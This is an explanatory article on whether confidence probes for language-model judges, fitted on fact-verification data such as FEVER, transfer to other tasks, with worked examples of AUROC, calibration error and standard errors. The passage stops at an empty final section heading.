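# Do confidence probes transfer between tasks? Fact verification as a source of generalisable features

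## What a confidence probe is and how transfer is measured

A confidence probe is a small trained classifier that estimates how likely a language model's output is to be correct. It takes measurements of the model's internal activity, or of the text the model wrote, and returns a number between 0 and 1. A company that uses a model to check documents, for example, can accept high-scoring results and send low-scoring ones to a person for review.

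Fitting a probe requires outputs already marked right or wrong. Benchmarks, the public test sets on which researchers compare models, make marking easy because they come with answer keys. The outputs that people want to score in practice usually have no key. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of long free-form text such as biographies, where a purpose-built probe needs examples that are expensive to collect and annotate. Researchers can instead fit the probe on a benchmark, called the source task, and use it on a different task, called the target task. Transfer is the probe's performance on the target task without refitting there. The choice of source may matter a good deal. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) tried three sources and found that a probe fitted on fact verification, the task of deciding whether a claim is true, transferred best.

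### The classifier

Most probes are a single line of arithmetic:

p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

The list x contains the features, which are numbers that describe one output. The list w contains a weight for each feature, and w·x is the sum of the features after each is multiplied by its weight. Adding the constant b gives a total, z, which the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts to a number between 0 and 1. For example, a total of 0 becomes 0.5 and a total of 2 becomes 0.88. Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that bring p close to 1 for outputs marked correct and close to 0 for outputs marked wrong.

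An invented probe has two features: the share of reasoning steps that agree with the conclusion (weight 3) and the number of hedging words (weight −0.5), with b = −1. An output with 90% agreement and two hedging words totals 2.7 − 1 − 1 = 0.7 and scores 0.67. One with 50% agreement and four hedging words totals −1.5 and scores 0.18. Transfer means using the same weights on a new task. If every text in the new task, right or wrong, contains four extra hedging words, each total falls by 2, so the scores are all too low but their order stays the same. If hedging in the new task is instead associated with careful and correct work, the hedging weight has the wrong sign and the ranking also gets worse.

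Some features come from hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). Srey and colleagues compare 19 sets of features, drawn from hidden states, the probabilities the model gave to its output tokens, its attention (how strongly each token draws on earlier ones) and combinations of these. Qi and colleagues study judges, language models that evaluate a text and return a verdict. They compute seven numbers from the judge's trace, the written analysis that accompanies the verdict. Because this method needs only text, it suits commercial models that provide nothing else.

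Some authors use "probe" only for classifiers that read a model's internal representations. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) defines trained probes as methods that transform those representations, and lists access to the model's weights as a requirement. Qi and colleagues call their classifier a logistic regression, the standard name for the formula above. The arithmetic and the transfer problem are the same for both kinds of classifier, so "probe" in the wide sense covers both.

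### What the score is about

A probe learns whichever kind of correctness its labels record. Some labels record whether a statement is true, which doesn't depend on the model. "Paris is the capital of France" is true whichever model reads it. Other labels record whether a particular model answers a question correctly, such as "What is the capital of France?" When Mahaut and colleagues put the same set of short questions about people and things to eight models, the share answered correctly ranged from about 11% to about 27%, so each model needed its own labels.

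For a probe on a judge model, the label is whether the judge's verdict was right, which is different from whether the claim being judged is true. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) fits a linear probe with this label to the judge's hidden state at the last token. If the judge correctly rejects a false claim, a truth probe should score the case near 0 and a verdict probe should score it near 1. If a judge is equally accurate on true and false claims, knowing whether a claim is true gives no information about whether the verdict is right. Qi and colleagues predict the correctness of verdicts, so their result does not concern a general detector of true statements.

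### Fact verification and FEVER

Pan, Zhang and Kan (2023), in *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification*, reduce fact verification to a claim, a piece of evidence and a label. The best-known dataset of this form is FEVER, which Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built from Wikipedia. One of its claims is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. The evidence is two sentences from different pages, one placing the riots in Los Angeles County and the other describing the county as the country's most populous. Both sentences are needed to justify the claim's label, Supported. The other two labels are Refuted and NotEnoughInfo.

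Annotators wrote all 185,445 claims in FEVER specifically for the dataset. They took sentences from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular pages, turned them into short claims, and then altered the claims by paraphrasing them, negating them, swapping one person or thing for another, or making them more general or more specific. Annotators who had not seen the original sentence then labelled each claim and, for Supported and Refuted claims, recorded the sentences that justified the label.

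The label records what the evidence shows about a claim, which can differ from whether the claim is true. Thorne and colleagues discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian". A Wikipedia sentence describes her as a Colombian singer, and most readers would call the claim false. Annotators were told to choose NotEnoughInfo, because a person can hold two citizenships and they were to set aside their own knowledge of the world. A model that answers from memory that the claim is false would be marked wrong.

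"Fact verification" can also mean checking a claim from memory. Mahaut and colleagues give their models statements, such as a false one about Victor Hugo's birthplace, with no passage to consult. The models must rely on what they learned in training, so a probe that works may be detecting signs of missing knowledge. Qi and colleagues used 500 FEVER claims, half Supported and half Refuted, and supplied the human-selected evidence with each. Their judge only had to compare two short texts, so its errors are mostly reading errors, and a probe could detect those without detecting gaps in knowledge.

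### Scoring a probe

The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a probe scores six outputs as follows.

| Output | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| In fact | correct | correct | wrong | correct | correct | wrong |

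Pairing each of the four correct outputs with each of the two wrong ones, C and F, makes eight pairs. F scores below all four correct outputs, which gives four pairs in the right order. C scores below A and B but above D and E, which gives two more. Six of the eight pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value well under 0.5 means that the probe tends to score wrong outputs above correct ones.

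AUROC is more useful than accuracy when errors are rare. If 95% of outputs are correct, a probe that calls every output correct has 95% accuracy but an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level. The share of wrong outputs (the base rate) also differs between datasets, which makes their accuracies hard to compare.

AUROC does not measure calibration, which is whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. If a probe is calibrated, about 80% of the outputs it scores near 0.8 are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts outputs into bins by score, takes the gap between average score and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin. With two bins in the example, A to D average 0.875 but only three of the four are correct, a gap of 0.125. E and F average 0.5 and one of them is correct, so there is no gap. The ECE is 4/6 × 0.125, or about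 0.08. Halving every score preserves the order, so the AUROC stays at 0.75, but the ECE rises to 0.29 with the same two groups. ECE also depends on how the bins are drawn, a known weakness that Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge.

Real probes show the same split. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) fitted probes on the hidden states of four models that judged answers to medical exam questions. The average AUROC on unseen questions from the same dataset was a decent 0.775, but the average ECE across four writing styles was 0.341, which is too high to treat the raw scores as probabilities.

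### Early transfer tests

Work on the problem goes back to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They drew 30 answers from a model for each question in TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, and trained the model to predict from the question alone how often it would be right. They retrained the whole model along with an added output, which takes much more training than a modern probe. The largest version, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. With no further training it scored 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on writing Python functions, 0.624 on GSM8K (school maths problems) and 0.606 on LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage), but its calibration on new tasks was often poor. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, left the model unchanged and trained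 a small neural network on its hidden states. They wrote 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, having rejected FEVER because its claims depend on a passage. Trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, the classifier averaged 71% accuracy with one model and 83% with another, where guessing gives 50%. Their training statements were all affirmative, and *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that a classifier trained that way fails on negated statements.

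Azaria and Mitchell also tested their classifier on 245 sentences that one of the models had written. Its ranking of these sentences transferred better than its threshold. The best AUROC was about 0.76, but accuracy was only about 0.6 at a threshold of 0.5, because the classifier called most of the plausible sentences true. They used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold, which was near 0.9, and accuracy on the rest rose to about 0.7.

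### The transfer matrix and its reference score

Researchers now usually report transfer as a matrix, with one row per source task and one column per target task. *U-Space* (2026), a typical example, trains each probe on 256 labelled responses from one benchmark, uses 256 more to choose its settings, and then tests it unchanged on every other benchmark. The diagonal holds the self-fit scores, for which the probe is trained and tested on different examples from the same task.

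The fair reference for a transferred score is the self-fit score on the target task. In Kadavath and colleagues' results, a classifier trained on trivia scored 0.864 on trivia and 0.928 on arithmetic. Arithmetic was easier to predict, so the higher score doesn't show that transfer improved the classifier. When the training data also included arithmetic and two other tasks, the arithmetic score was 0.987, so transfer had lowered it by about 0.06. On LAMBADA the same comparison gives 0.606 against 0.853, a loss of about 0.25. Mishra and colleagues instead measure the fall from the source dataset's score, which mixes the loss from transfer with any extra difficulty of the target.

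*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a third measure, how many percentage points more accurate a probe is than always guessing the more common label. Averaged across three datasets, a probe on a Llama model beat that guess by 18.9 points on the dataset it was trained on and by 15.2 points on the others. Transferred probes on a Gemma model and a Qwen model did worse on average than the guess. The procedure and datasets were the same for all three models, so transfer depends on the model as well as on the pair of tasks.

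### What changes between source and target

The mildest change between training and test data is a change of topic. When Mishra and colleagues trained on seven medical specialties and tested on eight others from the same exam, AUROC fell by about 0.03. Rewriting the exam's textbook prose as patients' questions, clinical notes or slang lowered AUROC by about 0.10.

Changing the dataset within one task can lower a probe's score more. The same medical probe lost 0.12 on one new set of exam questions and 0.21 on another, though all three sets were multiple-choice medical tests. Fact verification has the same problem, so using it as a source task always means using a particular dataset. Pan and colleagues trained models to assign the fact-verification labels. Probes do a different job, but this is a good test of how similar the datasets are. A model trained on FEVER scored 62 out of 100 on VitaminC,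 another set of claims based on Wikipedia, while a model trained on VitaminC scored 87.

A change of task, such as from trivia to code, alters the kind of error the model makes. Authors differ on what counts as a change of task. Srey and colleagues group their seven datasets into question answering, yes-or-no verification and multiple choice, and count transfer as cross-task only if it is between datasets in different groups. By that rule, transfer between the two medical exams stays within one task.

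The answer format can also change while the question stays the same. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear probe while models answered Yes or No to whether a proposed answer was correct. When the models replied with A or B, or a full sentence, the probe's AUROC stayed within 0.009 on average of that of a probe fitted to the new format. When the question became whether the answer was *incorrect*, which reverses the meaning of Yes, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.650. A probe fitted under the negated question reached 0.805, so the information was still in the hidden states, but the original weights no longer decoded it correctly. This matters for judges because one set of instructions may ask whether a summary is accurate and the next whether it contains an error.

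## Turning a judge's verification steps into confidence features

VERDI's features depend on how the judge sets out its work, so the method begins with the judge's instructions. Qi and colleagues at the job-search company Indeed wanted to check a language model's statements about job applicants, such as "the candidate has 5 years of Python experience", against the applicants' résumés. If the prompt is simply a request for a brief analysis of whether the statements are accurate, the judge can answer in one vague sentence, which gives a probe nothing to measure.

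VERDI's prompt has three steps, and the judge completes them all in a single call:

1. List each claim in the text. If there are none, answer YES.
2. Look for evidence for each claim in the source, and label the claim VERIFIED, FABRICATED (no supporting evidence) or NOT_FOUND (impossible to check).
3. Combine the labels. If every claim is VERIFIED, answer YES. If any claim is FABRICATED, answer NO.

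The judge returns its answer and its analysis as JSON, a text format that other software can read easily.

This accuracy check is one of eight yes-or-no criteria in the company's system, each with about 476 human-labelled examples. The stepwise prompt raised the accuracy of one judge, GPT-4.1-mini, by 7.6 percentage points on this criterion and by 0.2 to 10 points on three others. Accuracy fell on two others, from 95.6% to 82.1% for job details and from 100% to 91.4% for logical plausibility. Qi and colleagues attribute these falls to outdated human labels, and a review confirmed 67 such labels. A probe fitted on outdated labels would learn to give low scores to some correct verdicts.

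### Why the method avoids token probabilities

The usual measure of a judge's confidence is the probability the model assigned to its answer token, here "yes" or "no". Many commercial models do not provide it. As of March 2026, Anthropic offered no token probabilities for any Claude model, and OpenAI offered them for GPT-5.4 only with reasoning switched off, which also removes the reasoning that VERDI scores. Even when available, the probabilities can be almost identical. With GPT-4.1-mini and JSON output, 99.4% to 100% of them exceeded 0.999 on the three public benchmarks Qi and colleagues used.

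The lack of access is a stronger reason than the lack of variation, because AUROC depends only on order, and 0.9991 still ranks below 0.9998. On SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries, token probability had an AUROC of 0.371, so wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities than correct ones. Reversing the order would give 0.629. VERDI scored 0.717, but its regression used labelled examples to learn the direction of each feature, and the token probabilities were not adjusted in this way. For one open-weight judge, Qwen3.5-27B, the reversed token probability would score 0.675 on SummEval, above VERDI's 0.637. Token probabilities also worked reasonably well on some of the company's own criteria, with an AUROC of 0.840 for whether a listed skill was relevant.

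### The seven features

VERDI has three structural features. Step-Verdict Alignment (SVA) measures whether the judge's intermediate conclusions agree with its verdict:

SVA = steps that agree with the verdict / steps that reach a conclusion

Claim-Level Margin (CLM) measures how one-sided the results are:

CLM = claims on the majority side / all claims

If three of four claims are VERIFIED, the margin is 0.75. The margin cannot fall below 0.5 when there are two possible outcomes, and its calculation does not use the verdict. Qi and colleagues do not specify which of the two outcomes a NOT_FOUND claim counts towards.

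Evidence Grounding Score (EGS) measures whether the judge's quotations are real:

EGS = length of quotations found in the source / length of all quotations

A quotation counts as found if at least 80% of its words match the source. Invented quotations therefore lower the score, but real quotations that have nothing to do with the judge's conclusion don't.

The four surface features are counts of the words, hedging words (such as "however" and "unclear"), negations ("not", "no", "never") and quotations in the trace.

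### Extracting the conclusion of each step

To compute alignment, a program has to work out what each step concluded. Qi and colleagues tried two extractors. One uses regular expressions (text-matching patterns) to find phrases such as "confirmed" or "no evidence". It is fast and always gives the same result, but it fails if the judge words its conclusions unexpectedly.

The other extractor is a small language model trained for natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It takes a pair of sentences and returns scores for entailment, contradiction and neutral, according to its Hugging Face documentation, *Cross-Encoder for Natural Language Inference*. VERDI uses it to test whether each step entails or contradicts the verdict. Qi and colleagues give its size as 33 million parameters, but *MiniLMv2* (2020), which introduced the underlying model,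 lists 81 million for that configuration. It is still small enough to process a whole trace in under two seconds on an ordinary processor.

Neither extractor is always better. On the accuracy criterion, where the judge labels each claim in a fixed vocabulary, alignment had an AUROC of 0.821 with regular expressions and 0.666 with the inference model. On skill relevance, where the reasoning is looser, regular expressions gave 0.528 and the inference model 0.886. The wrong choice can reduce alignment's AUROC almost to chance, and finding the right one requires some labelled examples.

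### A worked example

Qi and colleagues illustrate the features with an invented candidate. The judge checks three claims against the résumé:

| Claim | Evidence in the résumé | Label | Agrees with NO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python developer with 5 years' experience | Python 2019–2024 | VERIFIED | no |
| Led a cross-functional team of 12 | none | FABRICATED | yes |
| Certified AWS Solutions Architect | AWS SAA-C03, 2023 | VERIFIED | no |

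One of the three claims is FABRICATED, so the verdict is NO. Only one step agrees with that verdict, so the formula gives an alignment of 1/3. Qi and colleagues report 2/3 and note that two steps align with NO. Two of the claims are VERIFIED, so 2/3 is the correct value for the margin. The reported alignment may be a slip in the example. If the software computes alignment the same way, it would duplicate the margin in traces like this one.

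The reported grounding score also differs from what its formula gives. The trace contains five quotations, three that repeat the claims under test and two from the résumé. If only the résumé quotations match the source, they account for 5 of the 20 quoted words, which gives a score of 0.25. The reported value is again 2/3, with a note that two quotations were verified in the source, so the calculation may have divided those two by the number of claims. Under the printed formula, quoting every claim before checking it can lower a judge's score.

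### When one false claim decides the verdict

The example has a more general problem. Under the rule that any fabricated claim means NO, a correct NO can have very low alignment. Suppose a text makes ten claims and one of them is false:

| What the judge does | Verdict | Correct? | SVA | CLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the false claim and answers NO | NO | yes | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Misses the false claim | YES | no | 1.0 | 1.0 |
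| Finds the false claim but answers YES | YES | no | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The correct verdict has the lowest alignment of the three, lower even than the 0.9 for the judge that contradicts its own finding. Whenever the judge follows the rule, a YES has an alignment of 1, while a NO has an alignment equal to the share of claims labelled false. The feature therefore partly measures which verdict the judge gave and how many claims the text contained. A more direct check would apply the rule to the judge's labels and compare the result with the verdict. It would flag only the last row, where the two differ.

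Despite this, alignment on the company's accuracy criterion was higher on average for correct verdicts (0.925) than for wrong ones (0.685). That could happen if most of the texts were accurate, since most correct verdicts would then be YES. On a task with many long texts that each contain one error, the same positive weight on alignment could lower the scores of correct verdicts.

FEVER mostly avoids the problem. Thorne and colleagues asked annotators to put a single piece of information in each claim, and the claims average 9.4 tokens. There is usually only one thing to check, so a correct "refuted" verdict need not conflict with several verified claims. But the margin has little use on FEVER, because it equals 1 whenever a text contains only one claim.

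### Combining the features

Qi and colleagues standardise each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that word counts and fractions are on the same scale. They then fit a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The penalty and the small number of features limit overfitting, where a classifier learns chance patterns in its training examples.

The last step is Platt scaling, which adjusts the scores so that they behave as probabilities. It replaces the regression's output, s, with sigmoid(A·s + B), with the constants A and B fitted to labelled data. If A is positive, the ranking of the outputs stays the same.

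For each test, Qi and colleagues split the dataset into five parts, fitted the probe on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been the test set. The resulting scores are called self-fit scores.

With the newer GPT-5.4-mini as judge, ECE on six of the company's criteria ranged from 0.021 to 0.115. The highest value was for whether a text contains any claims about the candidate, where 99.6% of 471 verdicts were correct. Almost all of that error must come from scores that were too low, because a score cannot exceed 1 and, with 99.6% of verdicts correct, overconfidence can add at most 0.004 to the ECE. Qi and colleagues nevertheless describe the probe as overconfident on this criterion. The reported AUROC of 0.902 for it also depends on only about two wrong verdicts.

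### Results on the public benchmarks

The main tests used GPT-4.1-mini on three benchmarks. SummEval contributed 1,681 pairs of news articles and machine-written summaries, and the judge decided whether each summary was consistent with its article. FEVER contributed the 500 claims described earlier, and SciFact 500 scientific claims with evidence from biomedical abstracts.

| Confidence measure (AUROC) | SummEval | FEVER | SciFact |
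|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.371 | 0.523 | 0.511 |
| Trace length | 0.561 | 0.574 | not reported |
| Best single feature | 0.675 (SVA) | 0.718 (negation count) | not reported |
| All seven VERDI features | 0.717 ± 0.03 | 0.737 ± 0.07 | 0.910 ± 0.04 |

VERDI also did better than CoT-UQ, which samples five lines of reasoning and measures their agreement, and so takes five times as much compute. VERDI scored 0.737 on FEVER against CoT-UQ's 0.582, but its lead was only 0.015 on a 500-pair sample of SummEval.

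SciFact's score is the highest, which Qi and colleagues attribute to the clearer structure of biomedical abstracts. The prompt may also have contributed, since it was structured differently for SciFact. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, SciFact's score was lower, at 0.798. The scores with that judge were 0.755 on SummEval and 0.662 on FEVER, reversing the order of those two benchmarks. With three sizes of Qwen judge, scores ranged from 0.637 to 0.681 on SummEval and from 0.560 to 0.699 on FEVER.

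On SummEval, whether a verdict counts as wrong depends on a cutoff. Experts rated each summary's consistency from 1 to 5, and Qi and colleagues counted a summary as consistent if its average score was at least 4.3. *TRUE* (2022), a collection of datasets for testing measures of factual consistency, requires a 5 from every expert. If two of the three experts gave a summary 5 and the third gave it 3, the average is 4.33. A judge that calls this summary inconsistent is wrong under Qi and colleagues' rule but right under the one in *TRUE*, so a probe would learn different things from the two sets of labels.

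The three-step prompt was not essential for the features. When Qi and colleagues instead asked the judge only to explain its reasoning step by step, AUROC rose from 0.709 to 0.754 on SummEval and fell from 0.722 to 0.658 on FEVER. Both changes were within the margin of uncertainty.

### Which features matter

Qi and colleagues refitted the probe with subsets of the features to find out where its performance comes from. The last two columns give results on the company's own data, one for each of the two GPT judges.

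| Features (AUROC) | SummEval | FEVER | Company data, GPT-4.1-mini | Company data, GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVA alone | 0.562 | 0.529 | 0.698 | 0.628 |
| Three structural features | 0.565 | 0.704 | 0.715 | 0.689 |
| Four surface features | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.843 | 0.717 |
| SVA and surface features | 0.645 | 0.751 | 0.834 | 0.740 |
| All seven | 0.642 | 0.750 | 0.832 | 0.754 |

Within a single task, most of the predictive performance comes from simple counts. The surface features alone beat the structural features alone in three of the four columns. Adding the structural features to the surface features improves AUROC by 0.060 on FEVER, by less on SummEval and with GPT-5.4-mini, and not at all on the company data with GPT-4.1-mini. The margin and the grounding score add almost nothing to alignment and the surface features.

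Structural features are weak except on FEVER. Alignment is close to chance there, but all three structural features together reach 0.704. Most of that gain probably comes from the grounding score, since the margin should rarely vary on claims with a single fact.

On SummEval, alignment alone scored 0.562 in this comparison, down from 0.675 in the main results, and the full feature set scored 0.642, down from 0.717. Qi and colleagues do not explain the difference. A smaller sample may account for some of it, since the full feature set scored 0.667 on the 500-pair sample.

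On FEVER, the best single feature was the number of negations in the trace, which scored 0.718, within 0.02 of the full feature set in the main results. The way annotators wrote the claims may explain this. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found that 83% of FEVER training claims containing "did not" are labelled Refuted, as are 90% of those containing "yet to", compared with about 20% of all training claims. Annotators often made a true claim false by negating it, and a judge analysing such a claim is likely to repeat the negation in its trace. If the judge makes more mistakes on negated claims, or on refuted ones, the negation count would predict errors because of how annotators wrote false claims. Qi and colleagues do not report the judge's errors by type of claim, so this explanation remains untested.

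### Errors that alignment misses

VERDI assumes that when a judge reaches a wrong verdict, its reasoning often contradicts that verdict. But on FEVER, 59% of the wrong verdicts had an alignment of at least 0.8. In these cases, the judge had misread the evidence or faced a borderline claim, and most or all of its steps pointed to the same wrong answer. The other 41% had lower alignment, but many correct verdicts probably did too, since alignment alone had an AUROC of only 0.529.

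Qi and colleagues' results suggest that signals computed after the judgment can detect some of the consistent errors, contrary to their conclusion that no such signal could. If the seven features ranked every low-alignment error perfectly and did no better than chance on the rest, the AUROC would be 0.41 × 1 + 0.59 × 0.5, or about 0.71. The measured scores were 0.737 and 0.750. The excess is within the margin of uncertainty, but perfect ranking of the low-alignment errors is very unlikely, so the other features probably detect some of the consistent ones.

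Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) independently tested a similar check in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*. They ran a small Qwen judge on 293 claims drawn from FEVER, an adversarial version of FEVER, and the real-world claims in AVeriTeC. The judge gave a verdict and also marked whether each passage of evidence supported or refuted the claim. A program then rejected any "supported" or "refuted" verdict unless the judge had confidently marked at least one passage the same way.

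One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The judge had a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. It marked the sentence as refuting the claim and wrote that the claim was refuted, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Of ten judges tested on identical evidence, eight gave verdicts that contradicted their own passage markings, for a total of 27 contradictions. In 19 of the 27, the markings pointed to the right answer.

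Such contradictions are informative but rare. In the main test, the program rejected nine verdicts for lack of a matching passage. Six of the nine were wrong, compared with about a quarter of all verdicts, but the check caught fewer than one in ten of the judge's roughly 70 wrong verdicts. Pavlíček and colleagues also examined 33 claims that ended as "not enough information" although the judge had all the evidence it needed. An AI-assisted classification found that only five were contradictions between the judge's reasoning and its verdict. In fifteen others, the judge itself had declined to decide, usually because it did not draw an inference that the annotators had accepted. For example, it did not treat evidence that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a science-fiction film as refuting the claim that it is a horror film.

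## What the FEVER transfer result shows and how far it can be trusted

Qi and colleagues fitted the seven-feature probe separately on the company's data, SummEval and FEVER, then tested each version on all three datasets without refitting. The transfer matrix below gives each AUROC, followed in brackets by its difference from the AUROC of the probe fitted on the target dataset itself.

| Source | Company data | SummEval | FEVER |
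|---|---|---|---|
| Company data | 0.855 (self-fit) | 0.517 (−0.145) | 0.631 (−0.165) |
| SummEval | 0.574 (−0.281) | 0.662 (self-fit) | 0.570 (−0.226) |
| FEVER | 0.761 (−0.094) | 0.623 (−0.039) | 0.796 (self-fit) |

The FEVER-trained probe has the two smallest losses, and its contrast with the other transfers is larger when scores are measured from chance, which is 0.5. On the company's data, the self-fit probe scores 0.355 above chance and the FEVER-trained probe scores 0.261 above, so transfer preserves 74% of the advantage. On SummEval it preserves 76%. The other four transfers preserve between 10% and 44%.

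On each of two targets, weights fitted on one fact-verification dataset ranked verdicts better than weights fitted on one other dataset. Qi and colleagues take this to suggest that fact verification produces the most generalisable features, which is a broader claim than the results directly support.

### Weights rather than features

The seven features are the same in every row of the matrix, because Qi and colleagues chose them before fitting anything. Training on FEVER sets only their weights and a constant. Changing the constant or doubling all the weights wouldn't change the ranking, so the matrix compares only the signs and relative sizes of the weights. A probe on hidden states has thousands of inputs, and the source data determine which of them it uses, so a good source for VERDI may be a poor one for such a probe.

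Standardisation can alter the features' relative weights. VERDI divides each feature by its standard deviation, which differs between datasets. Suppose the standard deviation of word count is 20 in FEVER traces and 100 in SummEval traces. If the probe uses FEVER's value on SummEval, ordinary variation in length moves a score five times as far as it does on FEVER and may outweigh the other features. If it uses SummEval's value, length has the same influence as it had on FEVER. The two versions of the probe could therefore rank the same verdicts differently. Calculating SummEval's value requires a batch of its traces but no labels.

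The constant matters again when someone needs probabilities. AUROC does not measure calibration, so the AUROC of 0.761 on the company's data is no evidence that verdicts the FEVER-trained probe scores at 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

### Two comparisons and their uncertainty

Each column of the matrix has three scores, but one is self-fit, so each column allows only one comparison between sources. FEVER beats SummEval by 0.187 on the company's data, and it beats the company's data by 0.106 on SummEval. On FEVER itself, the company's data beat SummEval by 0.061. If each comparison were a coin toss, there would be a 75% chance that one of the sources won both of its comparisons. FEVER's two wins are therefore unremarkable on their own, and the evidence that it transfers better is the size of the gaps.

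Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of an AUROC, which is roughly how far the score would typically vary from one test sample to another. For an AUROC of A, with m wrong and n correct verdicts:

SE = √( [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / mn )

Q₁ is the chance that two randomly chosen wrong verdicts both score below a randomly chosen correct one. Q₂ is the chance that one wrong verdict scores below two correct ones. The usual approximations are Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

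A fifth of SummEval is 336 pairs. This calculation assumes that the judge was wrong on 50 of them and right on 286. For the FEVER-trained probe's 0.623, Q₁ is 0.452 and Q₂ is 0.478, so the three terms in the square brackets are 0.23, 3.15 and 25.70. Their sum divided by 14,300 is 0.00203, and the square root is about 0.045. (The approximations treat the two groups differently, and swapping the groups gives 0.040.) The 95% interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.71, so the data are compatible with almost no useful transfer and also with no loss.

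The company-trained probe's 0.517 has a similar standard error. If the two scores came from separate samples, the standard error of their difference would be 0.063, and the interval for the 0.106 gap would run from −0.02 to 0.23, which includes zero. But both probes score the same summaries, so an unusually easy sample would tend to raise both AUROCs. If their sampling errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.045 and the interval becomes 0.02 to 0.19, which excludes zero. Whether the interval includes zero therefore depends on the correlation, which only a paired test comparing the probes on the same items can estimate.

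The standard error also depends on the size of the test set. The 80/20 split applies to the self-fit scores, but a transferred probe can be tested on the whole target dataset. With all 1,681 pairs and the same error rate, the standard error of the 0.623 score would be only 0.020, and the gap would be clear even without a paired comparison.

Both calculations treat the summaries as independent, which they are not. *SummEval* (2020), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports ratings for summaries of 100 news articles, so Qi and colleagues' 1,681 pairs include about 17 summaries of each article. If an article is hard to check, the judge may make similar mistakes on many of its summaries, which would make the true uncertainty larger than the formula gives. A random split would also put summaries of the same article in both the training and test sets. This could raise the self-fit score,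 though a probe with seven weights has little capacity to memorise articles.

The 0.187 gap on the company's data is more reliable. With 20 wrong verdicts among 200, it would be about two standard errors even without pairing. With 760 examples, roughly a fifth of the company's data, and the same 10% error rate (76 wrong verdicts), it would be nearly four. FEVER is probably a better source than SummEval for the company's data.

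These standard errors treat the weights as fixed, but a different sample of source examples would produce different weights, and the matrix contains only one fit for each source. If the judge was wrong on a tenth of the FEVER claims, a training set of 400 claims would contain only about 40 wrong verdicts for estimating seven weights.

The self-fit scores are also uncertain. Under the same assumption, FEVER's 0.796 comes from 100 test claims with 10 errors, and its standard error is between 0.06 and 0.09. SummEval's self-fit score is 0.662 in the matrix, 0.717 in the main results and 0.642 in the feature comparison, so FEVER's transfer loss on SummEval is 0.039, 0.094 or 0.019, depending on which score is used. The loss in the matrix is small partly because SummEval's self-fit score there is modest.

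### No source from a different kind of task

An experiment can show that fact verification is an especially good source only if it also tests sources that are not fact verification. SummEval barely qualifies, since judging whether a summary is consistent with its article also means checking claims against a text. The company's data are more mixed, with three of the eight criteria concerning facts, one concerning relevance, and the others covering matters such as writing quality, plausibility and exaggeration. None of the three sources consists of a clearly different task, such as marking mathematics or choosing the better of two essays. Qi and colleagues restrict VERDI to verification, so the matrix could not have included a pairwise choice.

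Mixing criteria could also inflate the AUROC on the company's data, because a probe can score above chance just by recognising which criterion a trace belongs to, perhaps from its length or number of quotations. The judge's accuracy was 82.1% for job details and 91.4% for logical plausibility. With equal numbers of each, a probe that gave every plausibility verdict one score and every job-details verdict a lower one would have an AUROC of 0.60, even though it couldn't tell right from wrong verdicts within either criterion. If the company's scores pool several criteria, some of the 0.855 may come from such differences, which would be useless on SummEval or FEVER. The company's data would then look like a poor source for transfer for reasons unrelated to the task.

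FEVER is the only pure fact-verification source in the matrix, so the effect of the task can't be separated from the effects of the dataset's other features, such as its short claims, Wikipedia evidence and annotators' habits. Testing transfer from SciFact, another fact-verification dataset, could have helped, and Qi and colleagues had already collected the traces. If SciFact-trained weights also transferred well, the task would be a more likely explanation; otherwise, the advantage would probably be specific to FEVER.

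The VERDI matrix has six transfers among three datasets, and patterns across tasks can disappear even in much larger studies. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether the difference in accuracy between two tasks predicts how badly a judge's calibration fails when it is fitted on one task and applied to the other. They examined 448 transfers among eight domains, using eight judges. The correlation was 0.25, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers being judged. They computed the intervals by resampling whole judges and whole domains, because transfers that share the same eight domains are not independent observations.

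### Which features carried over

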